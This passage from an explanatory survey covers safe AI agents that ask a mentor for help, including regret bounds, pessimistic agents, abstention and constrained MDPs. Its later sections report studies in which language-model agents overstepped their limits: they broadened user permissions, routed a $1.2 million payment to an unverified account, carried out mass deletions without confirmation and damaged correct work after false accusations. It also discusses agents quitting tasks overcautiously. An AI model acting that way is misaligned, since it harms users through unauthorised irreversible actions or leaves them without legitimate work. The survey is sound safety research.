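| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

At one step per second, 10¹² steps take about 32,000 years. These are upper bounds, so an agent in a favorable environment might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues call them "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask for help across the whole space. They point out that the exponent isn't this large because of irreversibility, since Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same one in 2012 for problems where every error is recoverable.

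The theorem proves that an agent can in principle be both self-sufficient and safe, but it is almost useless for estimating how often a robot with a dozen sensors would call its operator.

### Pessimism instead of distance

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent that asks for help less and less often and needs no measure of similarity. It assigns a probability to each model in a countable list of models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case across those models.

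The agent also uses randomness to decide when to ask. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It hands control to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. The probability of asking tends to zero over time, and in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

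They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to define the event or recognise it as bad. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, the agent's list of models includes one that is identical to the true model except that all reward stops forever once E happens. Until E happens, the two models predict the same observations, so experience can't make this model less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

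The required β can be extremely high. Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1% and the bleak one a thousandth of that. A 99% guarantee then requires a β of 99.99999%. If the agent first became nearly certain of the true model during a long period under the mentor's control, a β of 99.999% would be enough.

The theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike, so an agent this cautious would also leave harmless new things to the mentor. It can still outperform the mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

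Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the limit, and their agent can run only with very simple models. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a large negative reward. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen also show that regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), whatever the number of dimensions.

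That exponent looks much better than the one for similarity, but mentors again have to do a lot of work early on. At step t, the agent starts a random handover with probability t^(−1/3), lasting ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, so that the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion. The regret measure also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count damage already done. Protection against that damage has to come from the separate theorem about unprecedented events, which protects people only if the mentors are safe.

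### If the mentor is fallible or absent

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per step, they have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

The mentor must also answer every request immediately. The office workers and tired operators described earlier would not meet this condition. The algorithm does not specify what to do when the mentor doesn't answer, so a designer has to supply a safe default.

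Liaw and Plaut study an agent that cannot ask for help but can abstain for a reward of zero. The agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations but may do unlimited harm elsewhere. It acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear when situations are drawn repeatedly from any fixed distribution.

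But an agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because none can explore safely. Abstaining also relies on doing nothing being harmless, which isn't true for a car already in the oncoming lane.

### Can a system tell what is unfamiliar?

The similarity test assumes that the agent describes situations so that close ones are similarly dangerous, and that it measures the distance between them perfectly. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the description would have to place the two far apart for the test to work.

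Even a low error rate in the test matters, because the risk accumulates. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations in which acting alone carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and in each one its test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly letting it act alone. The expected number of catastrophes is 1, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 37%.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments, including grid mazes, video games and a robot arm. The agents had mastered easier versions of the tasks but had never practised with the expert. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in simulation, was among the strong methods. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed a dedicated detector of unfamiliar inputs in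 10 of the 19 environments.

The experiment used programs as experts and scored each method by reward minus the cost of help, so it doesn't measure how often each method would have prevented an irreversible error. It does show that a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the component the guarantee relies on, can be less useful than the agent's own confidence.

Language-model agents have a more specific problem with similarity. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes for future sessions. The researchers then gave the agents these notes in 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem.

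Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in less than 1% of runs on average. With notes, Sonnet took it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding. One agent routed a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

A model judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said, so the agents lost the limits of the permission when they wrote it down. But agents given the full transcript instead of a note still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. They treated a payment as similar to a clean-up. Both tasks came with the same instruction ("no need to check"), but an error would have different consequences in each, so a useful measure of distance for such agents has to include the stakes.

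### Simple rules for today's agents

None of these experiments runs the algorithms with guarantees. Developers of language-model agents use cruder rules, some of which don't require a cost of assistance or a probability of error. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always needs the user's approval to upload a file and never needs it to scroll a page. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask.

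Such a rule is useful because agents don't reliably stop on their own. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes cases in which agents carried out a mass deletion or a public broadcast without asking for confirmation, simply because the action was in their instructions.

A related rule blocks destructive actions until the agent cites checkable evidence or the user confirms a second time. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this rule on agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes. The agents often responded by damaging correct work, and the rule cut this over-correction by about 72%. Simply instructing the agent to find evidence first cut it by 69%. The rule prevented damage even when the agent had accepted the false accusation.

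In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 language models to quit a task whenever they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Across 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

The averages combine models that behaved differently. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while most of the open ones rarely quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and more than doubled its safety score, and GPT-5 quit 12%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The small loss in helpfulness probably also reflects the tasks, which the researchers chose to be hazardous and on which most models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The tests included no routine work that an overcautious agent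 might abandon unnecessarily.

### Limits on the probability of failure

Designers who can't quantify how bad a catastrophe would be can instead limit its probability. In a **constrained MDP**, the planner chooses the policy with the lowest ordinary cost among those that keep a measure of harm, such as the chance of a crash, below a fixed limit.

Suppose one plan costs 5 and has a 1% chance of catastrophe, and another costs 9 and has a 0.1% chance. If the designer limits the chance of catastrophe to 0.5%, the planner must choose the second plan. It would make the same choice without the limit if each catastrophe added a penalty of more than 4/0.009, or about 444, to the cost. If the second plan cost 905 instead, the limit would still select it, but the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to do the same. A designer who sets a limit doesn't have to choose a penalty, but each limit implies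 one, and it varies from case to case.

The limit also has to cover the right period. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day with a 0.1% risk each will average one catastrophe a day. To keep the risk over a whole year below 1%, the risk per delivery has to be below about 1 in 36 million. By the earlier calculation, confirming that by testing would take around 110 million deliveries without a failure.

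A cap therefore takes the place of the unknown loss, but the risk is still unknown. Some methods require the system to know from the start which actions break the constraint. Others learn the constraint without outside help, but according to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the two most relevant ones require the system to already have a policy with a margin of safety, restart periodically and observe the safety costs. A robot in a new building, with no restarts and no record of near misses, meets none of these conditions, so it still needs to be able to ask a person for help.
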